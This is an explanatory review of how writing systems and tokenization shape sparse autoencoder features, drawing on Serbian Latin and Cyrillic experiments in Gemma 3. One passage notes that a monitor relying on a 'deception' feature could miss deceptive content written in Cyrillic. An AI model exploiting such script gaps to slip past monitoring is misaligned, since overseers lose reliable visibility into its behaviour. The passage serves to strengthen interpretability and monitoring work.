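# Script and tokenization effects on sparse autoencoder features in language models

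## What is a feature, and how could it respond to writing instead of meaning?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It reconstructs each snapshot of that activity from a few of its thousands of units, which are called features. Many features seem to respond to a recognizable subject, such as diseases or the names of politicians. Researchers use these features to look up what is happening inside a model.

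A language model receives text in a particular script, split into pieces by a program called a tokenizer, and a feature may respond to the script or the pieces rather than to the meaning. A feature that seems to represent snow may respond only to the letters s-n-o-w. English text alone rarely reveals the difference, because meaning and spelling nearly always occur together. Serbian text can, because Serbs write the same language in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets (linguists call this digraphia), and a fixed table converts one spelling into the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used Serbian as a test bed for SAE features because switching scripts changes the writing completely but keeps the words and meaning the same.

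### From letters to tokens

In Serbian, "Children love snow." can be written in Latin script as *Deca vole sneg.* or in Cyrillic as *Деца воле снег.* Both versions have fifteen characters, and the letters a, e and o look the same in each, but computers treat them as different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has the Latin a at U+0061 and the Cyrillic а at U+0430. UTF-8, the usual way of storing those numbers, uses one byte for the Latin a (61 in hexadecimal) and two for the Cyrillic а (D0 B0). The Latin sentence therefore takes 15 bytes. The Cyrillic one takes 27, because its twelve letters take two bytes each and its two spaces and full stop take one each. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Thai and Chinese characters among those that need three bytes.

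Most language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE). Developers run BPE on a large corpus before they train the model. It starts with single symbols, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

A toy corpus shows what this does to rare spellings. Say it contains "snow" 20 times, "sneg" 6 times and "снег" twice. The most frequent pair is s+n, with 26 occurrences, so "sn" becomes a token. The next two merges complete "snow". If the vocabulary is full at that point, "snow" costs one token, "sneg" costs three (sn, e, g) and "снег" four. Two further merges would make "sneg" whole and still leave "снег" in single letters. Frequent strings get long tokens, in other words, and Serbian in Latin letters gets some of its merges from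 English for free. (A real corpus would be kinder to "снег", which happens to be the Russian word for snow as well.)

The "single symbols" that BPE starts from vary. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) distinguishes byte-level BPE, which starts from UTF-8 bytes, from character-level BPE, which starts from Unicode characters and typically falls back on bytes for the ones it lacks. Starting from bytes puts some scripts at a disadvantage. In the paper's data, English started at 1.01 bytes per character, Russian at 1.81 and Hindi at 2.51. Merging removed most of the disadvantage for Russian. After 256,000 merges on a multilingual corpus, English needed 0.215 tokens per character, Russian 0.232 and Hindi 0.325, so Russian's excess over English fell from 79% to 8%. The Hindi figure also depends on the rule that splits text into word-like chunks before merging. With an older rule, which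 splits Hindi words at their vowel signs, Hindi needed 0.506 tokens per character.

A script may need more tokens per word because its letters take more bytes or because it is rare in the tokenizer's training data. In *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) varied the frequency directly by training byte-level tokenizers on mixtures of English and Ukrainian. With no Ukrainian in the mixture, every Cyrillic letter stayed split in two, and a Ukrainian word took 11.89 tokens on average. That fell to 2.37 with a 10% share of Ukrainian and 2.11 with a 50% share. With training on Ukrainian alone, Ukrainian took 2.00 tokens per word, fewer than English at 2.34. These were small tokenizers trained on under a million words per language, so the absolute numbers will not carry over to commercial ones, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that two-byte letters inevitably make a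 script need more tokens.

Dobrovolskyi also ran word lists for five languages, each in both alphabets, through the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each language, the alphabet that needed fewer tokens was the one more common on the web: Cyrillic for Ukrainian and Kazakh, and Latin for Serbian, Azerbaijani and Moldovan. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment because Dobrovolskyi identified the dominant web script from general descriptions, not counts. It is also a little unclear how uneven the split between the two alphabets is in Serbian. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne treated them as about equally common in everyday life, but a few months later, in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) cited an estimate of roughly 70 to 30 in favour of Latin.

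Both of Karne's studies concern Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) lists an earlier Gemma's tokenizer among those built with SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer program. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) describes how such a tokenizer can work. Its vocabulary includes nearly all single characters in the training data, plus the 256 possible bytes to encode any others, and the space before a word becomes part of the word's first token. If Gemma 3 follows the same scheme, the two versions of the snow sentence start with the same number of symbols, even though Cyrillic letters take more bytes, and any difference in their final token counts must come from the merges.

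There is a gap. Karne measured it on 300 sentences from a translation benchmark, with these averages per sentence:

| Version | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Latin | 21.4 | 26.3 | 1.24 |
| Serbian, Latin | 20.1 | 39.5 | 1.98 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 20.1 | 45.0 | 2.26 |
| Russian, Cyrillic | 19.2 | 35.8 | 1.88 |

The alphabet accounts for the smaller part of this difference. Going from English to Serbian in Latin letters raises the number of tokens per word by about 60%, and switching Serbian from Latin to Cyrillic adds another 14%. Russian in Cyrillic takes fewer tokens per word than Serbian in Latin letters, which again fits an explanation based on frequency better than one based on bytes. These figures also depend on the tokenizer. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports that the same Greek text took 2.29 tokens per word in one model's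 tokenizer and 5.73 in another's, so a finding about scripts in Gemma may look different in a model with a different tokenizer.

The snow sentence might split into De·ca·vole·sne·g·. in Latin (six tokens) and Де·ца·во·ле·сне·г·. in Cyrillic (seven). This example is invented to fit Karne's averages, and the real split may differ. The full stop and the digits are the same characters in both scripts, so Karne's statement in *One Language, Two Scripts* that the scripts share no tokens whatsoever holds only for the words.

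### From tokens to features

Every token has an arbitrary number, which the model first uses to look up a vector called the token's embedding. The numbering doesn't connect "sne" with "сне", so any similarity between their embeddings comes from training.

The vectors then pass through the layers. In the notation of *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), $x_0$ is the input and each layer $h_i$ computes

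$$x_i = h_i(x_{i-1}).$$

Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP transforms each position separately. By the middle of the network, the vector at the last token of "снег" can encode that the sentence is about snow and children, that it is in Serbian, and that it is written in Cyrillic. The alphabet is useful for predicting the next token, which will almost certainly be in Cyrillic too.

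The full stop at the end has the same embedding in both versions, so any difference between the scripts at that position comes from earlier tokens through attention. Both of Karne's studies take their features from the last token of the sentence, which in ordinary prose is usually a punctuation mark.

An SAE takes the vector $x$ at one position after one layer and turns its $n$ numbers into $M$ feature activations, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released the SAEs for Gemma 3 that Karne used, and they write the encoder and the decoder as

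$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder computes one weighted sum of $x$ for each feature, plus a constant, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A feature therefore has an activation, which measures how strongly it is on for this text, and a fixed direction in the model's activation space (a column of $W_{dec}$). McDougall and colleagues prefer the word "latent", to distinguish it from any conceptual features the model may really have. Most other work, including Karne's, uses "feature", which makes it easy to forget that the match with a concept is a hypothesis.

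The basic training objective is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by $\lambda$. For the released SAEs, McDougall and colleagues replaced the second term with $\lambda\,(2/L_0^*)\,(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^*)^2$, which pulls the number of active features towards a target $L_0^*$, and added a penalty on features that fire very often. None of these terms measures meaning. A direction lowers the loss if it helps to reconstruct the activations with few active features, whether it corresponds to a subject, an alphabet or one common word.

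When is a feature "active"? It depends on $\sigma$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the JumpReLU version that Gemma Scope 2 uses:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Each feature has its own positive threshold $\theta$, set during training, and is active if the encoder's value for it exceeds that threshold. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty for active features.

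The choice between JumpReLU and TopK can affect comparisons between scripts. Under JumpReLU, each feature has its own threshold, so one text may have more active features than another. TopK keeps only the $k$ features with the highest values. A snow feature could therefore be inactive on the Cyrillic sentence only because a few Cyrillic features had higher values, even if its own value had not changed.

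JumpReLU also sets a feature to zero when its response does not exceed a threshold. At layer 31 of the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, Karne found an average of 22.4 active features per text, out of 16,384. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. For these, a slight dip in the other script would register as "off", even though the underlying response had barely changed.

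### Script-bound, token-bound and concept-tracking features

A script-bound feature fires depending on the script a text is written in, regardless of what the text means. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a very small one-layer model and found, among many other features, one for Arabic script. To the extent that such a feature is script-bound, a recipe and a news report in Arabic script should activate it similarly.

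A feature is token-bound if particular tokens, or short sequences of them, explain when it fires. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work on automatic explanations that responded to a fairly narrow phrase pattern, firing at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted firing on every "stop" still scored well, because it covered the cases where the feature fired, and the scoring gave little weight to those where it didn't.

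A concept-tracking feature fires on a meaning however it is written and does not fire on other meanings. Such a feature for snow would fire on "Children love snow", both Serbian versions, a Russian version, and a paraphrase that avoids the word "snow". It would not fire on "Children love soup". A clean example is harder to cite than for the other two kinds because it requires evidence of where the feature does not fire as well as where it does, and most published examples of features consist of texts on which the feature fired.

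Changing the alphabet changes both the letters and the tokens, so it cannot by itself separate script-bound features from token-bound ones. If a feature fires on *sneg* but not on *снег*, it may depend on Latin letters or on the single token "sne". Testing the feature on another Latin-script sentence without that token would help show which.

Many features will respond to both meaning and writing. Karne lists several features with content labels that fire on three of a sentence's four versions (English, Russian, and Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic script) but miss the fourth. One labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, except in Serbian Cyrillic. Another, labelled "political leaders", also misses only the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu. The "diseases and conditions" feature misses the Serbian Latin version instead.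 A feature that fires in both English and Russian, which use different alphabets, can hardly be detecting letters alone, but the writing still affects it. One sentence per feature is too little to show how much, particularly for features whose activations are close to their thresholds.

### Comparing two active sets

Most of the experiments on scripts start with whole sets of features and not with single ones. The researcher runs the same sentence through the model in two versions, lists the features that are active in each (the active set), and measures how far the two lists agree. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features that the two sets share divided by the number that occur in either:

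$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the Latin sentence activates features {3, 17, 42, 88, 105} and the Cyrillic one activates {3, 17, 42, 201}. They share three of the six distinct features, so the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

Two sets of equal size that share two thirds of their features have an overlap of only 0.5, because the score counts the unmatched features from both sets. Two unrelated Serbian sentences will also share some features, such as ones that respond to Serbian in general or to the end of a sentence. Researchers therefore compute a random baseline, the overlap between unrelated sentences, and measure how far the overlap for matched pairs exceeds it. Both of Karne's studies found that the same Serbian sentence in two alphabets activates far more of the same features than two unrelated sentences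 do.

The overlap between sets of active features ignores how strongly each feature fires. It can be high even when a few features are tied entirely to one script, so a high overlap doesn't show that any particular feature is shared across scripts.

### Why anyone should care which kind it is

People choose features by their labels and then act on them, whether or not anyone has established what the features respond to. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can look up the features of Gemma 3 and read short descriptions written by a language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a page on that site, links to a demonstration on safety-relevant features. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the company acknowledged that its interpretability team had moved away from basic research on SAEs, but it also released SAEs for every layer of models up to 27 billion parameters.

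An auditor might search a model for a feature labelled "deception" to learn whether the model represents deception, and a monitor might raise an alarm whenever that feature fires. Karne gives a hypothetical in which the feature works mainly in English and weakens in Serbian Cyrillic, so the same deceptive content goes unnoticed when written in Cyrillic. The study gives this worry some support, because features with content labels missed Serbian text more often than English text. The opposite error is also possible. A feature labelled "Russian politics" that mostly responds to Cyrillic would raise a false alarm on a Bulgarian recipe.

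The third common use is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes, hoping to get more of the concept in the output. If the direction encodes both the concept and a script, steering may also push the model towards writing in that script.

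## Why do sparse autoencoders learn features for particular tokens and scripts?

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training assigns them to whatever lowers the loss most. The basic loss given earlier makes the benefit of one more feature easy to estimate. Suppose the feature fires at a share $p$ of all positions, removes $\Delta$ of squared error each time, and costs $\lambda$ for being active. If the rest of the dictionary stays the same, the average loss falls by

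$$p\,(\Delta - \lambda).$$

In an invented example with $\lambda = 1$, two possible features each remove 5 units of error and add a sparsity penalty of 1 when they fire. One responds to the token "the", at 1 in 25 positions, and lowers the average loss by 0.16. The other responds to mentions of snow in any wording or language, at 1 in 10,000 positions, and lowers the average loss by 0.0004. The first lowers it 400 times as much only because it fires 400 times as often. A TopK SAE has no $\lambda$, but its limit on active features also favours those that greatly reduce error at many positions.

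This explains token features only if $\Delta$ is large for a single token, meaning that the current token accounts for much of the activation. That isn't obvious in a deep layer, where attention has already brought in information from the whole context.

### How much of an activation comes from the token

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared the residual stream at the end of 38,000 prompts with the vectors the same model produces for single tokens on their own. In every model and layer they examined, the final vector of more than 20% of prompts was closest to the vector for the prompt's own last token, ignoring differences in capitals and spaces. This was true even of a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, where a random match would almost never happen.

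They mostly studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, and a public SAE for it. They counted short token sequences in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and found many that occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence. The SAE reflects this imbalance, with more common tokens having lower reconstruction error and activating fewer features. The most common tokens each have their own feature, while rarer ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning.

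Dooms and Wilhelm then tried to predict which tokens activate which features. They ran every token through GPT-2 on its own and recorded the features it activated at layer 8 of 12. About 76% of the features responded to at least one token. Of these, 39% matched the prediction from their strongest token and 66% matched at least one predicted token, or roughly 30% and 50% of all features. The paper describes the matching in a single sentence, so the exact criterion is unclear. Overall, they estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mostly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens, with some features counted in both groups. A minority of features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these looked more semantic when the researchers read their examples.

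These shares probably overstate how many features are tied to particular tokens. A feature for snow that worked in every language would also fire on the token "snow" by itself, so it would count as predictable from a token.

According to the researchers' notes on the first 21 features of the SAE, nine respond to a single word or word fragment, such as "Pier", "told" or "Ste". One responds to "Ļ", which is how GPT-2's tokenizer displays a certain byte, most likely the last of the three bytes in a curly apostrophe. If so, the feature responds to part of a punctuation mark, which makes it a clear example of a feature without a meaning.

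Their remedy is to store one vector for each token in a table and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t).$$

Here $t$ is the current token and $W_{lookup}(t)$ is its vector in the lookup table. Training starts this vector as a scaled copy of the activation the model produces for that token alone, then adjusts it. The encoder doesn't use the table, so it determines which features are active as before. But the features no longer have to reconstruct the token, because the table already does.

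On layer 8 of GPT-2, SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. They also trained 6 to 10 times faster but used roughly twice the memory. Fewer than 5% of their features now responded to any token in isolation. The researchers also rated the complexity of 20 features from each SAE on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 without the table to 3.0 with it. The researchers call these ratings preliminary, and 20 features per SAE is a small sample.

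GPT-2 small is small and old, so its percentages may not carry over to current models. The paper's only check on a larger model used Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs trained on too little data. Replacing the model's layer 12 activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 7.6% without the table and 4.5% with it. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. The table still helps in Pythia, but these figures don't measure what share of Pythia's features are token-bound.

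The table has two weaknesses for studying scripts. First, Dooms and Wilhelm suggest saving memory by storing only the most common tokens. If the data is mostly English, the dictionary would still have to represent many Cyrillic or Devanagari tokens. Second, the table stores only single tokens. If the tokenizer splits "снег" ("snow") into сне·г, neither token's entry represents snow, so the SAE may still learn a feature for the pair.

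### Where a split word carries its meaning

A model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "сне" cannot contain information from the letter that follows. The model can recognize the word only at "г" or later. Researchers call this step detokenization.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B represents a whole word at the last token of a split word. They took the vector at that token, inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word, and checked whether the model wrote the whole word. It did so for 64% of the words with vectors from layers 5 to 7 (of 32), and for 77.4% with a vector from at least one layer.

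Another of their experiments shows how much the position matters. They shuffled the pieces of real English words to make nonsense words, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy was 89% with vectors from the last token but only 61% with vectors from the token before it, compared with 50% for guessing.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how language models assemble a word from its pieces. They took English words that have a token of their own, forced the tokenizer to split them, and measured how closely the vector at the last piece came to resemble the vector for the intact word. They then swapped parts of the computation between successful and failed splits to find which parts mattered. In an early layer, attention copies a weak signal about the first piece to the position of the last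 one, and the MLP there combines it with the last piece. Longer words take more layers because the signal passes through the pieces in between. In Llama 2, two-piece words were mostly assembled by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested.

An SAE in the middle of a large model therefore receives activations from after the model has tried to assemble tokens into words. Whether the assembly succeeds depends on where the word is split. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into ad·vanced, Llama 2 predicted almost the same continuations as for the whole word. When they split it into advance·d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of a new word.

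An SAE therefore encounters the same concept on different tokens in different scripts. In English, a snow feature can fire on the token "snow", which always occurs with the concept. In Cyrillic, it would have to fire on "г", a letter that also ends the word for "friend". The vector at that position contains information about both snow and the token "г", and the SAE has to reconstruct both. A researcher who compares the first token of each word, or looks for the feature on every token of the word, will find a difference between scripts even if the model fully represents the meaning in both.

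Most of this evidence comes from English. Busigin and Pinter could only use words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes the rare words and names that tokenizers actually split. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) applies detokenization to four low-resource languages in non-Latin scripts to choose new entries for a model's vocabulary, but it treats the success rate of detokenization as something to improve.

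Words in such languages can be split into many tokens. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which tests whether models match names across scripts, found that names in Devanagari took an average of 9.3 tokens in Gemma, 10.1 in Llama and 16.5 in Qwen. The number of extra tokens in a name barely correlated with the gap in the model's performance between scripts (the rank correlation was 0.02 with English prompts and 0.06 with Marathi ones). Splitting a word moves its meaning to a later position but doesn't necessarily make the model understand it less well. Experiments that change the splits while keeping the script the same can test this more directly.

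### Which scripts get detailed features

The formula $p(\Delta - \lambda)$ also applies to whole scripts, with $p$ measured on the SAE's training text, which may differ from the language model's. In mostly English training text, "snow" might occur at 1 in 20,000 positions, "снег" at 1 in 20 million, and any Cyrillic text at 1 in 500. If each feature again removes 5 units of error and adds a penalty of 1, a feature for "snow" lowers the average loss by 0.0002, one for "снег" by 0.0000002, and one for Cyrillic in general by 0.008. The SAE would learn the Cyrillic feature long before the one for "снег".

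We would therefore expect common scripts to get many narrow features, for individual words and topics, and rare scripts to get a few broad ones that respond to the script as a whole. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 is consistent with this. That result is now dated, because their model had a single layer and an SAE on a deep model has far more to represent than the script. But the loss is what favors broad features for rare text, and its basic form hasn't changed.

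Larger dictionaries have room for narrower features. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2, the smallest had no capacity for individual tokens, the medium-sized ones had features that covered several tokens, and the largest had features for specific tokens. A larger SAE might thus replace a general Cyrillic feature with several features for common Cyrillic tokens, which would be more detailed but no closer to representing meaning.

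The tokenizer adds to the imbalance. *LangMAP* (2026) found tens of thousands of Latin-letter pieces in each of the eleven tokenizer vocabularies it examined. A tokenizer with very few Devanagari pieces splits Hindi almost letter by letter. A feature for a common English token often represents a whole word, while one for a common token in a heavily split script may represent only a letter.

These claims about scripts are inferences from the loss and from experiments on token frequency. A direct test would train two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, one on mostly English text and one on a balanced mixture of scripts, and compare their features. Neither Dooms and Wilhelm nor Bricken and colleagues ran this test, which would also show how much of the problem lies in the language model itself, because an SAE can't recover a distinction that the model never learned to make in Cyrillic.

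### Features that go silent where they should fire

The loss that makes some features too narrow can also make features that look general miss some tokens. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this with first letters, where the right answer is clear. At layer 3 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it found a feature that fires on tokens starting with S. The feature was a good detector by the usual measure, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.81, but it did not fire on the token "short".

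The model could spell "short" correctly because a second feature, which responds to various forms of that word, supplied the information instead. This feature's direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so the two contributions were similar. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

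This effect, called feature absorption, follows from the same loss. The token "short" always starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two active features, "short" and "starts with S", for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the SAE instead adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaves the general feature off, the reconstruction is the same but the penalty is only $\lambda$.

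To check that this was the cause, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four known features. When the features fired independently, an SAE recovered all four exactly. They then changed only the firing pattern, so that feature 1 could fire only when feature 0 did. The SAE's unit for feature 0 now switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and its unit for feature 1 pointed in the combined direction of both features. The data contained no noise, and the SAE had exactly as many units as there were features, so neither noise nor the wrong number of units can explain the result.

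Absorption occurred in every SAE tested on real models, including hundreds for Gemma and smaller numbers for Llama and Qwen. It was more frequent in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at a time, so training a larger SAE does not fix it. The measure of absorption is conservative because it counts a case only if the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2, because the information about the first letter has moved to a later position by then.

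None of this involved a second script, but scripts form the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption. All text in Serbian Cyrillic is Serbian text, so an SAE could use one fewer active feature by adding the direction for "Serbian" to a Serbian Cyrillic feature and keeping its general Serbian feature off for Cyrillic text. The general feature would then seem specific to the Latin alphabet, although the model represents "Serbian" in both scripts. Similarly, a weather feature could stay off for the English word "snow", which is common enough to have its own feature, but activate on rarer spellings. A feature being inactive in one script is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept there, since another feature may represent it.

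In the letter experiments, one layer 0 feature also responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider such splits fairly harmless because both features are easy to find. One of the lowercase feature's strongest activations is on "la" in the middle of the Serbo-Croatian word *naplaćuje* ("charges"). The feature detects the letter even though the token is only a fragment of a word, and the language doesn't matter. The Cyrillic spelling, *наплаћује*, has no Latin "l" for it to detect.

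Some features near the model's output also relate to first letters. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which fire on more than 10% of all tokens and which researchers had often suspected were accidents of training. They computed how each feature at layer 25, the last layer of the same Gemma model, changes the likelihood of output tokens. For 114 features, at least 90 of the 100 most strongly affected tokens began with the same character. Of these features, 21 were dense, a fifth of all the dense features in that layer.

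These features concern the first letter of the next token, whereas Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of the current token. The feature for R fires on 16% of tokens and affects "RI", "rb" and "getR". Narrower features cover combinations such as "br" and fire on fewer than 1% of tokens. All ten examples in the paper involve Latin letters.

Because the next token is usually in the same script as the text so far, versions of a sentence in two scripts may activate different features in the last layers even if the model has represented their content identically. Sun and colleagues found that dense features in early layers mostly track tokens and positions, those in middle layers track more conceptual properties, and those in the last layers control the output. They could explain fewer than half of the dense features, mainly in one model, so this is a rough guide to which layers to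 search for meaning. But it suggests that comparing scripts in the final layer would exaggerate their differences.

### Averaging over longer passages

If reconstructing one token at a time encourages token features, one response is to stop doing that. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their simplest version, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over a chunk of $L$ tokens,

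$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t,$$

and reconstructs the average. Cross-Chunk instead takes the average of one chunk and predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so no information can leak from one to the other. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both.

Averaging activations over a chunk weakens whatever changes from token to token and preserves whatever stays constant. If the token-specific parts of the activations were independent and had a mean of zero, the average of 128 of them would have less than 1% of the squared length of a single one. The effect is smaller in real text because words repeat. Cross-Chunk weakens token-specific information further, because a detail of wording helps predict the next passage only if it also appears there.

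The researchers trained all versions on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, using a billion tokens of mostly English text. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs on the same data: BatchTopK, which chooses the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs, and Temporal, which encourages neighbouring tokens to activate similar features. To classify a feature, they showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated it. The feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept and no rule about surface form could explain the pattern. 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's.

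Cross-Chunk was the best at finding another passage from the same document among 749 candidates when the two passages had few words in common. The right passage was in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. The SAEs also differed in how well they detected backtracking, where a text describes someone abandoning a plan and trying another. After a language model rewrote such passages without giveaway words like "wait", Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

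That last comparison, 66% against 5%, is a stress test for the token-level SAEs. The rewriting removed the words that had activated their features, and a second set of passages, without any backtracking, kept those words to provoke false alarms. Wang and colleagues reasonably defend this as realistic for anyone searching for reasoning that lacks obvious keywords. On the original passages, however, Temporal detected the most. Mean-Chunk also came last among the four SAEs, by small margins, on all three measures of how well their features group scientific papers by field. All these results come from one layer of one model, and a language model wrote the reasoning passages and another judged the features.

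Chunk-level features are also less precise. Such a feature shows that a passage of at least 32 tokens is about snow, but not which word made the feature activate. That may be acceptable for searching documents, but it is a drawback for tracing how a model arrives at its next token.

Averaging probably does not help with scripts at all. The alphabet stays constant throughout a passage, as the topic does, so the average preserves both. Cross-Chunk may even strengthen script features, since the next chunk of a Cyrillic document is nearly always in Cyrillic and a script feature predicts this well. Wang and colleagues varied the wording of their test passages but not the script, so their results do not show whether this happens. Training on pairs of passages with the same content in different scripts would remove the advantage of a script feature, and some researchers have tried a version of this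 with translations.

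## Does the same sentence in two scripts activate the same features?

In large models, the same sentence in two scripts activates mostly the same features. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a Serbian sentence in Latin letters shares about 19 of its roughly 22 active features with the same sentence in Cyrillic. In the smallest Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, a sentence shares hardly more features with its transliteration than with an unrelated sentence in the same alphabet.

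Both findings come from two studies by Karne. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, from March 2026, Karne compared models of five sizes on a small set of short sentences. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, from June, Karne used more sentences, had native speakers check the paraphrases, and examined every layer of one large model before studying feature labels.

### Why Serbian is a good control

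Testing how script affects features requires two texts that differ in script and as little else as possible. Most pairs of texts differ in other ways too. Translation also changes the words. Romanizing Hindi keeps the words but replaces the usual spelling with one that the model has probably seen much less often. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that romanized text shares few language-associated features with the same text in its native script, but Karne objects that either the Latin letters or the unfamiliar spelling could be responsible. Hindi and Urdu are closely related and use different scripts, but their vocabularies differ and no simple table converts one script into the other.

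Serbian is naturally written in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Nineteenth-century reformers designed both alphabets to have one letter per sound, so each Cyrillic letter has exactly one Latin equivalent. Three of the 30 Latin letters consist of two characters: Cyrillic љ, њ and џ become *lj*, *nj* and *dž*.

Converting Serbian text from Latin to Cyrillic is less reliable than the reverse. The *nj* in *konj* ("horse") is the single Cyrillic letter њ, but in *injekcija* ("injection") it is the two letters нј, so the correct spelling is инјекција. Similarly, the *dž* in *nadživeti* ("outlive") is дж rather than the single letter џ. A program that always converts *nj* to њ will misspell инјекција as ињекција, which may split into different tokens.

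Karne avoided the problem in both studies by starting with Cyrillic text. The March study also tested the conversion by going from Latin to Cyrillic and back, which can't detect this error because the misspelled ињекција converts back to the correct *injekcija*. This limitation doesn't affect the experiment, since its texts were converted from Cyrillic to Latin. Anyone who starts from a Latin-script corpus would need a list of exceptions or a native reader.

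Two differences remain even in this design. The model has probably read more text in one alphabet than in the other, and the two alphabets are shared with different languages. Croatian and Bosnian, which are very close to Serbian, use the same Latin alphabet, while Serbian Cyrillic shares most of its letters with Russian. Any effect of the alphabet therefore includes the effect of the other text the model has read in it.

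The other limitation is that transliteration keeps every word in place. If *sneg* and *снег* activate the same features, the model may only have learned that they are the same word. That is more than recognizing letters, but it doesn't show that the features represent a concept regardless of how it is worded. Karne therefore also compared paraphrases and translations.

### Thirty sentences in five models

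For the March study, Karne assembled 30 sets of three English sentences, each 7 to 13 words long: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Serbian versions in Cyrillic, a fixed table converted them to Latin script, and a language model checked the translations. This gave 270 texts in all.

Karne ran each text through Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. At three or four layers per model, an SAE with 65,536 features processed the vector at the last token, and every feature with an activation above 0.1 counted as active. (The cutoff probably made no difference. At the one layer for which Karne later published the SAE's own thresholds, the lowest was 201, so any feature that fired at all was far above 0.1.)

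Averaged over all models and layers, the same sentence in the two alphabets had an overlap of 0.58, and paraphrases in the same alphabet had an overlap of about 0.54. When both the wording and the alphabet changed, the overlap was 0.47. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets had an overlap of 0.28, and unrelated Serbian and English sentences had 0.19.

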